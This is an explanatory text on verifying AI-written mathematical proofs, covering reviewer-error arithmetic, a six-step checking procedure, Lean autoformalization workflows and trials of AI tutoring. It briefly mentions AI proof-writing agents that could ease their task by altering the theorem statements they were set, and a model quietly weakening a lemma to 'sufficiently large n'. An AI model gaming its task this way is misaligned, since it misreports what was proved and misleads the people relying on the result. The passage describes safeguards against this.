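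The Lean Language Reference says that in everyday work with Lean, the blue double check marks beside a theorem are enough to show that it has a proof. AI-written code that nobody has reviewed needs a further check with the tool comparator.

A major theorem needs the most checking because other people will use it without rereading the proof. If the proof is short, as with the unit distance problem, independent readings by specialists can be enough. A very long proof needs to be checked by the kernel of a proof assistant, and an expert needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. With either method, readers who want to know why the theorem is true still need an explanation.

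### What a second reading adds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's proofs are right 80 per cent of the time, and that a reader passes 95 per cent of the right proofs and misses the error in 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, the reader passes 760 of the 800 right ones and 60 of the 200 wrong ones. A proof that passes is therefore right with probability 760/820, or about 0.93.

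A second reader now checks the 820 proofs that passed. How much this check adds depends on whether the two readers make the same mistakes.

| Second reader | Right proofs that pass | Wrong proofs that pass | Probability that a passed proof is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 722 | 18 | 0.976 |
| Misses 80% of the errors the first one missed | 722 | 48 | 0.938 |
| Repeats every judgement of the first | 760 | 60 | 0.927 |

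A second reader who judges independently catches most of the wrong proofs that the first reader missed, while one who repeats the first reader's judgements catches no more. A second language model probably falls somewhere in between, because models make many of the same errors. A person who has seen the first reader's favourable report may not be fully independent either.

Even a 0.976 probability that a proof is right is not very reassuring if a paper depends on many such proofs. If a paper has 20 lemmas and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are right is 0.976²⁰, or about 0.61. The probability is higher if one misunderstanding tends to spoil several lemmas at once, but a paper with errors will then tend to have more wrong lemmas.

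If four independent readers passed every lemma, the figure for the whole paper would rise to about 0.95. Few authors could find four such readers, and together the readers would reject nearly a fifth of the correct proofs. Formal proof is much better for long chains of lemmas.

The result also depends a lot on how likely the model's answer was to be right before checking. For a famous open problem, 5 per cent might be more realistic than 80. One pass by the same reader would then raise the probability to only 14 per cent, and a second independent pass to 35 per cent. A check that is good enough for a routine lemma can therefore leave a claimed solution to a famous problem more likely wrong than right.

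The same invented numbers give a rough idea of when a reading is worth the time. The first reader catches an error in 140 of the 1,000 proofs, or 14 per cent. If an undetected error would waste 100 hours of later work, a reading saves 14 hours on average, so a ten-hour reading is worthwhile. If an error would waste one hour, the reading saves about eight minutes. This estimate leaves out the time lost when a reader rejects a correct proof, and an error in a published theorem also wastes the time of people other than the author.

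### Six steps, in order

The quickest checks should come first, since a false statement may fail in a minute and nobody then needs to study its proof. Suppose a model supplies a lemma stating that for every positive whole number *n*, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* is at most ln *n* + 0.6, where ln is the natural logarithm. Its proof cites Euler's theorem that the difference between the sum and ln *n* approaches 0.5772… as *n* grows. Trying *n* = 1 shows that the lemma is false, because the sum is 1 and the claimed bound is 0.6.

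1. **Fix the statement.** Write down what each symbol means, which values it can take and what the lemma assumes, before reading the proof. Here *n* can be any whole number from 1 upwards. If the model later proves something for "sufficiently large *n*", it has changed the statement.
2. **Try small and extreme cases.** At *n* = 1,000 the sum is 7.485 and the bound is 7.508, so the lemma holds. At *n* = 1 the sum is 1 and the bound is 0.6, so the lemma is false. Somebody who tried only large numbers would have missed this.
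3. **Compute numerically.** A short program shows that the bound fails for *n* from 1 to 21 and holds from 22 up to any limit the user cares to test. This suggests a corrected lemma, for *n* of at least 22, but does not prove it.
4. **Open every cited source.** Euler's theorem is real, but it gives only the limit of the difference. It implies that the bound holds from some point onwards, and does not identify that point as 22.
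5. **Rewrite the proof without the model.** This exposes the missing idea, which is that the difference always shrinks. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 adds 1/(*n* + 1) to the sum, but adds more than that to the logarithm, because the area under the curve 1/*x* between *n* and *n* + 1 is greater than 1/(*n* + 1). Once the difference is below 0.6, it therefore stays there.
6. **Formalise the step most in doubt.** Here that is the case *n* = 22, where the difference is about 0.5998 and a badly rounded logarithm could give the wrong answer. A formal proof would have to include a rigorous bound on ln 22.

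If a step changes the statement, as the third does here, the checking has to start again from the first.

Formal proof need not wait until the other checks have succeeded. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, suggests that people formalise a proof they are unsure of to see whether it breaks. The best-known example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Peter Scholze proposed it in December 2020 to test one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin completed it in July 2022. For a mathematician with suitable AI tools, formalising a doubtful step may now be quicker than rewriting the proof by hand. Rewriting is still worthwhile, because the proof Lean accepts may use a different argument, in which case the author learns nothing about their own.

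### How Taylor uses Lean for research papers

Mitchell Taylor, a researcher with little programming experience, reckons that about ten hours of Lean classes were enough to check later that a model had formalised a paper correctly (*Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026). Taylor took the course at ETH Zürich in autumn 2025, taught by a collaborator, Jaume de Dios Pont, and was probably the worst student in the class. In February 2026 De Dios Pont suggested trying formalisation with language models, and within a month they had two of their joint papers in Lean.

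Taylor lets a model write Lean with little human input when the aim is to find out quickly whether a theorem is correct. Taylor takes more control when exploring the structure of a proof or a whole field, and guides the definitions and statements. Taylor thinks people probably understand a theorem most deeply when they formalise it themselves to Mathlib's standard, because they have to find the best way to state and prove it.

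Formal proofs also serve as "checkpoints" in long papers. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts, which must all fit together at the end. If each of six parts has a 0.976 probability of being right, the probability that the whole argument is right is only about 0.86. Authors who formalise each part as they finish it can try a riskier idea in the next one without worrying about errors in the earlier parts.

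Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, give a basic set of prompts for papers of up to 150 pages that need no outside results except those in Mathlib. They advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, which takes much less time than learning to write proofs. One of their exercises is a game in which a model produces two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and the players have to find the error.

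A suitable theorem for this game, adapted from one of the guide's examples, is that √(*xy*) is at most (*x* + *y*)/2:

```
theorem mean_bound (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2
```

The symbol ℝ stands for the real numbers. If a model left out the assumptions `hx` and `hy`, the theorem would be false for *x* = *y* = −1, so nobody could prove it. Replacing `0 ≤ x` with `0 < x` is harder to notice. The theorem would no longer cover *x* = 0, but it would still be true, and Lean would accept a proof.

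Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at Sorbonne Université, also protects the statements. In Armstrong (2026), *Autoformalization is now very easy*, one AI agent first maps which results depend on which others. It then has the main theorems and key lemmas written in Lean and freezes them, so that the agents writing the proofs cannot make their task easier by changing a statement. A cheap model writes much of the code and gets about 80 per cent of it right, and stronger models repair the rest. With this approach, Armstrong and collaborators formalised a 145-page paper in about 36 hours.

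These results come from enthusiasts with good equipment. Armstrong recommends a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, ideally both, and runs up to twelve agents on a server with many processors. David Muñoz-Lahoz has created a Lean library for Taylor's field. More than a dozen people in the field have formalised papers, including Lukas Liehr, who had never used Lean before March. This is good evidence that a beginner with experienced colleagues can learn the method, but it doesn't show that every author could do it in a weekend.

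Other tools make the author's part explicit. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that stops and prompts the author whenever a statement has more than one possible reading. It describes each proposed repair in ordinary mathematical language, and the author can accept or decline it. It also links each piece of Lean to the statement it formalises, which makes it easier to see whether the two agree. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) divides the work similarly for papers in economics and computation. A model writes the Lean, Lean checks it, and people check the translation with a model's help.

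### What students learn from checking

A researcher who needs a correct lemma may not mind how it was found, but a student usually needs the skill more than the answer. Several controlled trials have tested how AI help affects students' skills.

Success on practice problems was a very poor guide to what students had learned in an early trial with nearly a thousand students in Turkish high schools (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). Students who could use GPT-4 freely solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without it, but scored 17 per cent worse on a later test without AI. A third group used a version that gave hints and withheld the answers. They solved 127 per cent more practice problems than students who had practised without AI, but did no better on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant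 do worse on tests*.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with GPT-5 among adults solving fraction problems. In the second experiment, which had 585 participants after exclusions, those with access to the AI lost it without warning before the last three problems. They solved 71 per cent of these, against 77 per cent for the control group.

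The result varied with how people had used the AI.

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

The groups had scored about equally well on a short test beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. The experiment also lasted only about 15 minutes, which is too short to show what happens over a school year.

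Longer trials have had mixed results. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some were randomly assigned to practise maths with Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach them rather than give answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, a small gain similar to that from the same practice platform without AI. The students seldom used the tutor when it might have helped. The median student messaged it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

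*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a university trial with 2,379 students in several subjects. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the course's online system by 0.90. The tutor may have drawn students away from other work that would have taught them more.

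Other trials have found benefits. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five British schools. Pupils who had help from LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils who had only human tutors. The trial was small, and the developers ran it.

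In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic, technical but not mathematical, and write an essay about it. A week later, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher on a test taken without it. The gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write the essay.

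These results are fairly consistent with each other if AI helps students who use it to understand the work and harms those who use it to avoid the work. That explanation is plausible but not established, because the comparisons between types of use were not randomised. In AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Stanford researchers counted 52 studies that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in their March review, and still judged the evidence sparse. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reports that several favourable summaries of the research are deeply flawed.

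None of these trials measured whether students learn to check a proof, but a student who only confirms that an answer is right gets little practice at it. Given the argument in Weber's study that 3 divides *n* if it divides *n*², a student could confirm the conclusion by looking it up and never ask why the step works, though that question will be useful again in the next proof.

Teachers can make students ask such questions. Benjamin Friedman recalls on Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians in training routinely had to defend claims that their teachers challenged, even when the teachers probably did not doubt them. Lean can do some of this by showing at once which step fails, whereas a marked exercise might take a week to come back. The student then has to repair the step. If a model does the repair, the student ends up with a correct proof but misses most of what the exercise was meant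 to teach.
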